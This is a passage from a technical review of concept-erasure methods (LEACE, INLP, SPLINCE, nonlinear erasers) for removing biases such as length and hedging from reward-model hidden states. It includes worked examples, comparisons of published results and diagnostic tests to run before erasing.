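Removing $p$ from $h$ is still equivalent to replacing the weights $A$ with $A - (Ap)\,p^\top$. But there is no longer a single vector $w$, because the effect of a small change in $h$ depends on the text. The average bias gap on the construction pairs may also remain nonzero. Suppose that after the removal one pair still moves an input of the GELU from 0 to 1 and another moves it from 0 to −1. The shifts average zero, but the outputs change by 0.84 and −0.16, which average 0.34. The exact formulas apply again if one estimates and removes the direction after the GELU, where only the linear weights $v$ remain.

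Fein and colleagues describe taking the last token's hidden state in every model. But this model's head uses the first token, so editing only the last token's vector at the final layer could not change its score. Their edit did change the scores, so their code presumably handles this model differently.

Other reward models have a head that varies with the prompt. ArmoRM, the second model in Nadaf's study, scores 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share weights, so the formulas hold within a prompt, but $w^\top p$ must be computed separately for each prompt. The same direction may therefore carry a large bias on some prompts and almost none on others.

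After an edit at an earlier layer, later layers can rebuild the removed feature from other directions or other tokens, and they can spread a small change to many features. In one pair of responses that Nadaf examined, swapping the output of a component in the first layer changed the Skywork model's score by 30.31, although that component's direct contribution along $w$ was unremarkable. The cosine with $w$ is therefore a poor guide to how much bias an earlier-layer edit removes or how much quality is lost. Measuring these requires running the edited model on both the bias pairs and the quality pairs.

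## Choosing an eraser and knowing what it guarantees

Projecting out the difference-of-means direction orthogonally is one of several ways to remove a feature from hidden states. These methods, called erasers, differ in how many directions they delete and how they change the rest of the hidden state. Most are designed to achieve linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the feature does better than a constant guess. This is easy to achieve, but a nonlinear predictor may still recover the feature.

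### When a feature can't be read linearly

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean hidden state. For a yes/no label $z$, let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the means with and without the feature, and let $\pi$ be the share of texts that have it. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, z) = \pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

so equal means and zero covariance are the same condition.

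If the class means are equal, a linear predictor's average prediction is the same for every class, because it equals the prediction at the class mean. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average prediction, so always guessing that number does at least as well. If the means differ, consider a logistic regression that starts from the best constant guess, with all weights at zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $-\mathrm{Cov}(h,z)$, which isn't zero, so a small step along $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ improves on the constant guess.

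An affine eraser changes $h$ into $Ph + b$, which multiplies the covariance between $h$ and the label by $P$. It achieves guardedness if and only if $P(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0$.

One direction is always enough to erase a yes/no label, because there is only one difference of means to delete. A label with $k$ classes needs at most $k-1$ directions, so answer position with four options needs at most three. This holds however the model encodes the bias, so successful linear erasure is not evidence that the bias is simple. In the earlier example with shifts of (0, 3) and (3, 0), removing the average shift makes the feature linearly guarded, but both contexts remain biased. A bias that shifts hidden states by (0, 3) or (0, −3) equally often is linearly guarded before any edit.

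### The smallest sufficient change

Many matrices satisfy $P(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = 0$. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the affine map that changes the hidden states least, as measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. The formula is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}\,W\,(h - \mu).$$

Reading from the right:

- $h - \mu$ is the hidden state minus the overall mean.
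- $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, is a whitening matrix. It rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. (It has nothing to do with the reward head $w$.)
- $P_{W\Sigma_{hz}}$ keeps only the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the label, where $\Sigma_{hz}$ is the covariance between hidden states and label.
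- $W^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $W$, undoes the whitening.

For a yes/no label with $d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ and an invertible $\Sigma$, this simplifies to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d.$$

LEACE moves each hidden state along the difference of means $d$, just as plain subtraction does. How far it moves the state depends on the state's projection onto $\Sigma^{-1}d$, the direction a least-squares classifier would use. LEACE thus combines two of the estimators compared earlier, using the classifier to measure the feature and the difference of means to remove it.

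An example adapted from Belrose and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose that the first coordinate records quality (+1 or −1) and that the second is the sum of quality and a bias (also +1 or −1). All four combinations are equally common. The covariances are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{hz} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Quality | Bias | Hidden state | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
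|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The difference of means lies along the second axis, so the orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero and deletes the quality information in it. LEACE takes the inner product with $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{hz} = (-1, 1)$, which gives the second coordinate minus the first. This difference is exactly the bias, and LEACE subtracts nothing else. The mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for the orthogonal projection. Suppose the reward head is (0, 1), so the original scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2. After the orthogonal projection, all four responses score 0, while after LEACE they score 1, 1, −1 and −1, which ranks them by quality alone.

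The two methods are the same when $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that steering in erasure mode, which subtracts a hidden state's component along the difference of means, is LEACE when the data have zero mean and identity covariance. Hidden states in real models have strongly correlated coordinates, so plain subtraction usually changes them more than erasure requires. It still achieves linear guardedness, which doesn't depend on $\Sigma$. *MidSteer* also shows that subtracting twice the component ($\alpha = 2$ in the earlier notation) reverses the covariance with the label instead of removing it.

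LEACE needs more data than a difference of means does. With 4,096 dimensions, $\Sigma$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Five hundred contrast pairs supply only 1,000 hidden states, and a least-squares classifier can usually fit all their labels perfectly by exploiting noise. LEACE would then measure the bias along a mostly meaningless direction on new texts. A sensible remedy is to estimate $d$ from the pairs and $\Sigma$ from a much larger set of ordinary responses. The simplified formula sends $d$ to zero for any invertible covariance matrix, so the guarantee on the pairs still holds. Belrose and colleagues used about four million tokens to fit LEACE to language models. The method needs only running totals, so it can process this much data without storing the hidden states.

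An oblique projection can also lengthen vectors, which an orthogonal one never does. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, the hidden states in some models grew until the outputs became NaN (not a number). They fixed this by blending the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal one. The blend still sends $d$ to zero because both matrices do.

### How the linear erasers compare

| Eraser | What it optimises | Cost | Main weakness |
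|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (iterative nullspace projection) | Trains a linear classifier, deletes its direction, and repeats until classifiers can only guess | A new classifier each round | Deletes many directions and may still leave a signal |
| RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) | Searches for the orthogonal projection that makes the best linear classifier do worst | Gradient-based training against an adversary | Slow, and only approaches guardedness |
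| Mean projection | Deletes the difference of means at right angles | Two averages | Deletes anything else along that direction |
| LEACE | Makes the smallest change that achieves guardedness | Two averages and a covariance matrix | Takes no account of which information is useful |
| SPLINCE | Makes the smallest change that also keeps the covariance with a task label | As LEACE, plus task labels | Distorts hidden states when bias and task nearly coincide |

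INLP deletes the direction that a linear classifier uses to predict the feature. In the earlier two-axis example of hedging, the first round leaves 98% of the shift in place. The best linear classifier has an AUC of 0.84 before the deletion, and a newly trained one has an AUC of 0.76 after it. A second round lowers the AUC to 0.5 but deletes the entire plane, whereas mean projection reaches 0.5 by deleting one direction.

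The bias in this example is the simplest kind, a constant shift along one line, so the number of rounds INLP takes doesn't measure how many directions a bias has. This matters for interpreting INLP results on reward models. It also weakens the earlier inference from the smallest Skywork model, where a classifier still detected length with an AUC of 0.77 after one removal. If the removed direction had been the exact difference of means of the tested texts, a classifier refitted on those texts would have scored 0.5. The leftover signal may therefore come from the choice of direction or from testing on new texts, rather than from a length bias that runs along several directions.

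Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, an older language model. To remove part-of-speech information, INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and classifiers still did better than always guessing the most common class. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. When they tried to remove gender from representations of short biographies, only LEACE reduced classifiers to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

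They also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of seven newer language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which extends mean projection to labels with many classes. Deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69. Some of the rise comes from losing grammatical information, but SAL's damage to other features better explains the gap between the two erasers, which appeared in all seven models.

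SPLINCE addresses the case where the smallest change still removes something useful. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to LEACE's first:

$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy},$$

where $y$ is a label for the task, such as whether an answer is correct. Consider again the entangled bias with head (2, 1), quality shift (1, 0) and bias shift (3, 4). Orthogonal removal cut the quality margin from 2 to 0.8. A projection that sends (3, 4) to zero and leaves (1, 0) alone turns the head into (2, −1.5), which removes the average bias gap and keeps the full margin of 2.

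Satisfying both conditions requires a larger weight of the opposite sign on the second axis, and this weight grows as the two shifts become closer to parallel. For a bias shift of (10, 1), the new head would be (2, −20), so even small unrelated variation along the second axis would outweigh the effect of quality. If the shifts are exactly parallel, no linear map can satisfy both conditions. Holsteg and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the task can distort the hidden states, and that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

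A test on Llama models compared three erasers, SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE, using prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". It measured how much stereotypes and facts about a profession's gender affected the odds of "he" over "she". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds by 3.59. All three erasers brought this factor to between 0.79 and 0.85. The factor for factual gender, as in "waitress", started at 15.71 and became 5.90 with SAL, 12.14 with LEACE and 24.27 with SPLINCE, so SPLINCE amplified the useful signal. In Llama 3 8B, the factor for factual gender fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLINCE and to 7.68 with LEACE.

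The choice among these methods matters only because the reward head stays fixed. Holsteg and colleagues proved that if two projections delete the same directions, linear models retrained afterwards without regularisation make identical predictions. In the table of four responses, (1, 0) and (1, 1) contain the same information, and a retrained head could use either. The existing head's scores, however, depend on where the eraser puts the remaining information. Mean projection on matched pairs is a reasonable starting point. LEACE and SPLINCE are worth trying if mean projection reduces the quality margin too much on held-out pairs.

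Another option is to separate the bias from the task before erasing. Pont and Garth (2026) trained a transformation of the hidden states to do this in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*. Across their datasets and erasers, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of task and feature by 21.89 points on average, with similar leakage. A reward head trained on the original hidden states might not work on the transformed ones.

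### What equal means leave open

Equal means don't imply an AUC of 0.5 for every linear score, just as an average gap of zero can hide a strong preference. If the comparison texts all score 0, the earlier gaps of −1 in nine cases out of ten and +9 in the tenth give an AUC of 0.1. Training a probe on the erased data would not reveal this, because the best linear probe is a constant, which has an AUC of 0.5. It is therefore worth computing the AUC of the reward score itself.

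Nonlinear predictors may still recover the feature, and the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both effects using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On new faces, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. Most of the information remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. With a linear reward head, this information can't produce an average score gap on the fitting data, though gaps that cancel across contexts remain. If the edit is made at an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers after it could turn the remaining information back into an average gap.

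Another problem arises when the feature correlates with the task. Erasure over all texts equalises the average scores of texts with and without the feature, even if one group really is better. At the hedging rates from *Wrong with Confidence* (24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones), if half of all answers are right, then 31% of hedged answers are right, against 54% of plain ones. Let $g$ be the score gap between right and wrong answers, the same for both styles, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average scores of hedged and plain wrong answers. Linear guardedness requires

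$$m_1 + 0.31\,g = m_0 + 0.54\,g,$$

so $m_1 - m_0 = 0.23\,g$. The corrected model must give hedging a bonus worth 23% of the gap between right and wrong. It has to score hedged answers above equally correct plain ones to make up for their being wrong more often.

He et al. prove the general result that if a feature and a task are associated, no representation can keep a linear task signal and be linearly guarded both overall and within each task group. This applies to every global eraser, including SPLINCE. Matched contrast pairs avoid the forced bonus because each answer appears in both styles, so hedged and plain answers are right equally often. Methods that estimate a direction from ordinary responses, such as *BiasReducer*, are susceptible to this bonus.

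To see how much this matters with real data, He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the feature to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The researchers fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained attackers to detect tubes on a second set, and tested on a third. They also built a variant, TC-LEACE, which removes the covariance between hidden states and tubes separately among images with and without a collapsed lung. This means removing at most two directions. The table gives AUCs for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays.

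| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, with a linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, with a neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE would have passed two common checks here. A linear probe on the fitting data scored 0.5, and the attacker scored 0.804, below the 0.886 possible by guessing from the diagnosis alone. But the representation still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had tubes. Before erasure, the linear probe detected collapsed lungs more easily in patients with a tube than in those without one. After LEACE, it detected them less easily in patients with a tube, the same reversal as the forced bonus for hedging.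 TC-LEACE removed 76% of the linear probe's loss but left about as much leakage within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

The benefit depends on how strong the association is. In the most strongly associated third of the CelebA pairs, TC-LEACE cut the loss on comparisons between people with and without the erased attribute by about two thirds. In the least associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, and the planned test over all pairs was not significant after correction for multiple testing. TC-LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination. Each fit had only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. The experiments used image models, so they don't show how large the effect is in a reward model, but the algebra applies to both.

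Subtracting the difference of means only from texts that have a feature can make the feature easier to detect. This correction requires a label for every text, which is available when, for example, a script detects Markdown. Belrose and colleagues derive a version that changes the data even less than ordinary LEACE. But when He and colleagues tested the same kind of correction on the X-rays, tubes became easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. The neural-network attacker's AUC rose by 0.066 to 0.142 above its level on the original representations. The subtracted difference included the effect of the collapsed lungs, so subtracting it only from images with tubes added a new signal that a tube was present.

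### Nonlinear erasers and the limits of perfect erasure

Nonlinear erasers are meant to make the hidden state statistically independent of the feature, so that no predictor can recover the feature. Kernelised erasure applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to the hidden state $h$ and then erases linearly in the new space. This protects only against predictors that are linear in $\phi(h)$. For example, suppose $h$ is a single number and $\phi(h) = (h, h^2)$. When the feature is present, $h$ is −1 or 1, equally often. When it is absent, $h$ is 0 half the time and otherwise $-\sqrt{2}$ or $\sqrt{2}$, equally often. Both groups have an average $h$ of 0 and an average $h^2$ of 1, so the eraser removes nothing, but a predictor that checks whether $h$ is −1 or 1 is still always right. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted with one kernel have generalised poorly to others.

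Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, instead minimise a measure of any smooth dependence between the edited hidden states and the label. It is called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, and its estimate from $n$ texts is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K C L C).$$

Here $K$ holds the similarities between every pair of hidden states, $L$ holds the similarities between their labels, and $C$ subtracts the averages. The value is large when texts with similar hidden states tend to have the same label. With suitable similarity functions and unlimited data, it is zero only if the hidden states and labels are independent.

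Obliviator trains a network to lower this dependence on the unwanted label while keeping the dependence on the task and on the original hidden states. It then realigns the result to make the task information easier to find, and repeats both steps. Akbari and colleagues report better task performance than earlier methods at every level of erasure. But the output is a new representation, so one would probably have to retrain the reward head and lose the main advantage of a low-compute edit.

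Density matching maps each group's whole distribution onto a common one. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses this approach and sets out how much information it can keep. If the edited state $\tilde h$ reveals nothing about the label $z$, then

$$I(\tilde h; h) \le H(h \mid z).$$

The left side is the information the edited state keeps about the original, and the right side is the uncertainty about the original once the label is known. If the original state fully determines a balanced yes/no label, the bound allows perfect erasure to remove just one bit of information about that state. An eraser can reach this bound when the two groups have the same distribution up to a relabelling of their states.

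In experiments with synthetic data, INLP and LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the label. Two nonlinear erasers hid the label but collapsed the data into a small region. Density matching hid the label completely, but it reached the bound only when the groups had equal distributions. With real embeddings, it requires estimating those distributions in thousands of dimensions from a limited sample. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without serious damage, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

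The bound also measures only how many bits are kept, regardless of their use. With four equally common hidden states (hedged right, hedged wrong, plain right and plain wrong), merging the two right states and merging the two wrong states erases hedging and keeps correctness. Merging hedged right with plain wrong, and hedged wrong with plain right, also erases hedging and keeps just as many bits, but nobody could then tell a right answer from a wrong one without knowing its style. With the more realistic figures above, even the first merger leaks information about hedging, because hedged answers are right less often than plain ones. To make the groups match, an eraser could record 43% of the plain right answers as wrong, lowering the share of plain answers recorded as right from 54% to 31%, the same as for hedged answers. For a reward model, that would be far worse than the original bias.

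## Tests to run before erasing

An eraser's guarantee applies only to averages over the data used to fit it, so a reward model can stay biased even when the eraser works perfectly. Removing one direction can fail to remove a bias that runs along several directions, overlaps with quality, changes with the context, follows a curve, or reappears in later layers after an early edit. One can check for all five problems before erasing, mostly by using stored hidden states from contrast pairs, control pairs and quality pairs (a better and a worse answer in the same style).

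### Several directions

To test whether a bias lies along a single direction, you can stack the pair differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ as the rows of a matrix, without subtracting their mean, and compute its singular values. Each squared singular value is the total squared length of the differences along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Suppose a reward model favours long answers, and extra length shifts the hidden state by (0, 3) in maths but by (3, 0) in advice. With 50 pairs from each domain, both singular values are 21.2. If all 100 pairs had shifted by (0, 3), the singular values would be 30 and 0.

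Singular values don't change when some of the differences change sign. A shift of (0, 3) in half the pairs and (0, −3) in the rest also gives singular values of 30 and 0, although the average shift is zero. Comparing the length of the average difference with the typical length of a single difference distinguishes this case from a consistent shift.

Real pairs also differ in ways unrelated to the bias. If these remainders are five times as long as the shared shift, the shift accounts for only about 4% of the total squared length, so a small share for the top direction does not show that the bias has several directions. A better test is whether the top direction's singular value is clearly larger than any the remainders would produce alone. With 500 pairs, 4,096 dimensions and evenly spread remainders, a shared shift of length 1 would give a singular value of about 23, and the remainders would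 give none above about 7. Real remainders are not evenly spread, so it is better to compare against the singular values from an equal number of control pairs. Each value clearly above those marks a candidate direction.

Another check is the cosine between directions estimated from different datasets. A value near 1 is reassuring, but a low value can come from noise as well as from a real difference in direction. If the remainders are five times as long as the shift, two datasets with the same bias direction would give a cosine of only 0.44 with 20 pairs each, and 0.95 with 500. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared directions estimated from different numbers of pairs in 36 datasets on the behaviour of AI assistants. For most of the datasets, the direction from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from 500, and the direction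 from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95. These figures are consistent with remainders up to about five times as long as the shift.

Well-estimated directions can also differ without one being clearly better for steering. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built directions from the same questions using seven prompt formats. The cosines between the directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others.

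It is therefore better to remove the direction from dataset A and measure the bias that remains in dataset B. At the final layer this doesn't require running the model again. If $p_A$ is the direction from A and $d_B$ is the average difference in B, the remaining gap is

$$w^\top d_B - (w^\top p_A)(p_A^\top d_B).$$

If erasing each dataset's direction removes most of the other dataset's gap, one direction may be enough even when the cosine similarity between the two directions is modest. If a large gap remains, the bias has more than one direction that affects the score.

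### What agreement among pairs predicts

Most evidence on whether such measurements predict success comes from steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two language models by adding a difference-of-means direction. They used 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about traits and opinions. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended answer on almost half of the prompts. They suggested that some behaviours might have no linear representation, or might really be several behaviours, and left both ideas to future work.

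Braun and colleagues tested whether the differences within pairs predict how well steering works. They used Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets, in which each pair had one question with two answers, one that showed a behaviour and one that didn't. They averaged the activation differences of 250 pairs to get each direction, computed the cosine between each pair's difference and that average, and steered the model on 500 new prompts. Datasets with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer prompts that moved the wrong way, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering also tended to work better when the two groups of answers were further apart along the difference of their means, relative to their spread.

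This supports checking agreement among pairs, with some reservations. The study covers one model and one layer, and it added directions, whereas debiasing removes them. In his later thesis, Braun added instructions to the prompts, encouraging the behaviour on one side of each pair and discouraging it on the other. Directions from only ten pairs then had cosines above 0.95 with the full-data direction in most datasets, but steering worked no better. A shared instruction or a shared confound can raise agreement by shifting every pair in the same way, so control pairs are still necessary.

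Other quantities have predicted steering less well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the average difference and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested whether autoencoder features are harder to steer when other features point in similar directions. At three layers of a 2-billion-parameter model, the correlations between a feature's steerability and its cosine with the nearest other feature were −0.19, −0.29 and −0.14, so the cosine explains at most 9% of the variation in steerability.

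How well a concept lines up with the model's output is a much stronger predictor. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens, which applies a language model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to get a predicted next word. Across 24 concepts in five models, the lens's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Some of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

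For a reward model, the corresponding quantity is the overlap $w^\top p$ between the bias direction and the head, which you can compute exactly at the final layer. If the overlap is close to zero, either the score has no such bias on average or the bias lies in directions that the average misses.

### Overlap with quality

Even a direction on which all pairs agree may carry something useful, as agreement with the user does. The formula for the lost quality margin uses stored hidden states to predict the damage from erasing the direction, but the prediction depends on the quality pairs. These should include cases where the feature is a good sign, such as when the user is right, the answer is uncertain, or the user asked for a list. A general benchmark may contain few such cases.

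It also matters which pairs reverse. If 100 quality pairs each have a margin of 1, an average loss of 0.1 could mean that every pair loses 0.1 and none reverse, or that five pairs lose 2 each and all five reverse. If the user was right in all five, the edit would be removing useful agreement along with flattery.

Showing that a model represents the good and bad versions of a feature differently isn't a sufficient test, because erasing a direction can still change both equally. Buchan compared a Llama model's activations when it agreed with whichever opinion the user stated and when it agreed with correct facts. The two sets varied in mostly different directions. Their subspaces had a similarity of 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, while random splits of the same data averaged 0.32. Yet both sets had equal projections onto the steering direction, so subtracting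 that component would change both by the same amount.

With a linear reward head, equal projections produce equal changes in score. But in Buchan's language model, steering at layer 8 reduced the first kind of agreement by 89% and agreement with correct facts by only 14%, although both had started above 90%. The later layers evidently responded differently to the same steering in the two cases. The predicted loss is therefore exact for an edit at the final layer but only a rough guide for an edit at an earlier layer.

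### Effects that depend on context

Fein and colleagues used AllenAI's reward model to compare wrong answers with and without the same hedging sentence. The model gave the hedged version a higher score in 5.6% of maths questions and in 62.6% of questions from PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with believable wrong options. The hedge therefore did not always shift the final hidden state by the same vector. If it had, the linear head would have changed every score by the same amount, and the hedged version would have scored higher either every time or never.

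Such differences are easiest to study with a two-by-two design. Write four answers to each question: right and plain, right and hedged, wrong and plain, wrong and hedged. Let $d_R$ be the average shift from hedging a right answer and $d_W$ the average shift from hedging a wrong one. If right and wrong answers contribute equally to the bias direction $p$, the gaps left after removing it are

$$\text{right answers: } \tfrac12\, w'^\top(d_R - d_W), \qquad \text{wrong answers: } -\tfrac12\, w'^\top(d_R - d_W),$$

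where $w'$ is the edited head. The two gaps are always equal and opposite, since their average is zero.

Suppose hedging lowers the score of a right answer by 3 points and that of a wrong answer by 1 point, and that the difference between the two shifts is at right angles to $p$. Removal adds 2 points to both. Hedging then lowers the score of a right answer by 1 point and raises that of a wrong answer by 1 point, which is the order one would want. If hedging had instead lowered the score by 1 point for right answers and 3 points for wrong ones, removal would create the wrong incentives, with a 1-point bonus for hedging right answers and a 1-point penalty for hedging wrong ones. The average bias is the same in both cases before removal and zero in both afterwards. If the two shifts differ only in length, removal eliminates the effect of hedging on both right and wrong answers.

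The design can also show that no correction is needed. On PlausibleQA's general-knowledge questions, AllenAI's reward model scored plain right answers above hedged ones in 84.6% of cases where it could identify the right answer, and it usually scored hedged wrong answers above plain ones. Both preferences are desirable. On maths questions, it nearly always scored plain answers higher, right or wrong. A correction for the maths problem should therefore include a test on the general-knowledge questions.

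The bias is worth measuring separately for each answer letter, topic or format that might matter, as well as by correctness. Tan and colleagues balanced their pairs so that the target answer was "A" as often as "B", which kept the letter out of the average direction. Steering still worked better towards A in some datasets and towards B in others. Balancing a property in the pairs removes it from the direction, but the direction's effect can still depend on that property.

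### Curved encodings

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found a circle for months of the year as well as the one for days of the week. By moving hidden states around these circles, they showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a curved feature closer to length bias. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line, and its representation of that count moves along a twisted curve within about six dimensions as the count grows. The study shows that even a simple quantity can have a curved encoding, though a reward model may represent length differently, since judging the length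 of a whole answer is a different task from counting characters in a line.

Suppose answer length does follow a curve in a reward model, with hidden state $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where $\theta$ runs from 0 for the shortest answers to $\pi$ for the longest. Comparing the longest answers with the shortest gives the direction (−1, 0). With a head of (−1, 0.5), the scores are:

| Answer length | Hidden state | Score before | Score after removal |
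|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Medium | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The reward model now gives medium-length answers higher scores, and a policy would learn to write them. The removal would still look completely successful on the contrast pairs, and if all lengths between the extremes are equally common, the correlation between score and length is also zero. Sorting answers of equal quality into several length groups and comparing the groups' average scores after the removal would detect the problem.

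The standard test for curved encodings is to erase the feature linearly, train a small neural network and a linear probe to find it in the erased hidden states, and compare the two on new questions. If the network does much better than the probe, the eraser left information behind. This happened with the face photographs that He and colleagues studied.

The network can succeed even if the encoding isn't curved. In the earlier example with shifts of (3, 0) and (0, 3), texts with the feature are still 2.1 units to one side or the other of texts without it after the average direction is removed. A network can detect the feature by measuring the distance from the middle. If a separate linear probe in each context works just as well as the network, the bias depends on context and isn't necessarily curved. For a feature that varies by degree, averaging the hidden states at each level and plotting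 the averages along their main directions should also reveal any curve.

The choice of baseline also matters. Billa compared a network's accuracy with that of the logit lens and interpreted the gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. For geography facts, the network reached 100% and the lens 28%. But the network could change the hidden state before applying the output layer, while the lens had to use the state as it was. Even a linear rotation might have closed much of the gap. A trained linear probe also exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, though probably on an easier task. The gap therefore shows that the information doesn't line up with the output layer, but it doesn't show that the encoding is nonlinear.

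A linear correction can still work when the bias is curved. Removing two directions erases a circle, and removing about six would erase most of the character-counting curve, but with more risk of damaging the quality signal. If the head is fixed and linear, information that only a neural network can find is harmless as long as the scores stay flat across levels and contexts.

### Features that later layers rebuild

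Later layers can undo an edit. If you remove hedging from the last token's hidden state halfway through the model, the hidden states of the words "I'm not entirely sure" still represent it, and later attention layers can copy it back to the last token.

Models can also compensate for the loss of a component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) disabled single attention layers in a language model and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) saw the same after disabling individual attention heads in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overshot the original effect. Part of it came from the rescaling just before the output layer. These experiments removed components rather than bias directions, so they show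 that compensation is possible but not how much to expect after erasure.

The test is to erase the feature at several depths, for instance a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through and at the final layer, with a direction estimated at each depth. After each edit, measure the bias gap on new pairs and train a fresh linear probe on the final hidden states. Suppose the gap was 2.0 before any edit:

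- The gap is still 1.8 after the edit halfway through, and the probe finds the feature easily. The later layers have recovered it. If editing every token works where editing only the last one failed, they probably copied it from other tokens.
- The gap falls to 0.2, but the probe still finds the feature. The model has kept the information in a form that hardly affects the score, so no further edit is necessary.
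- The gap falls to 0.2, but removing a random direction of similar size has almost the same effect. The edit is disturbing the model in general.

No single depth suits every feature. Buchan's agreement direction worked best at layer 8 of 32. In Billa's experiments on a 26-layer Gemma model, steering a place name from London to Paris worked at layer 22 but had no effect at layer 13. Erasing at every layer, as in *LEACE*, gives the model fewer chances to recover what was erased but increases the side effects. Editing the reward head avoids the problem because no layers come after it.

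### What one removal does to a classifier

Fein and colleagues use a different test to support their division of biases into correctable and resistant. They ran one round of INLP. They reason that if a bias has one direction, a second classifier trained after that direction is removed should do little better than guessing. The table gives the AUC of the first and second classifiers for each reward model.

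| Bias | DeBERTa | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.837 → 0.608 | 0.996 → 0.509 | 0.999 → 0.587 | 1.000 → 0.655 | 1.000 → 0.770 |
| Position | 0.653 → 0.516 | 0.888 → 0.539 | 0.642 → 0.516 | 0.935 → 0.524 | 0.889 → 0.511 |
| Uncertainty | 0.812 → 0.525 | 1.000 → 0.546 | 0.869 → 0.524 | 0.931 → 0.561 | 1.000 → 0.516 |
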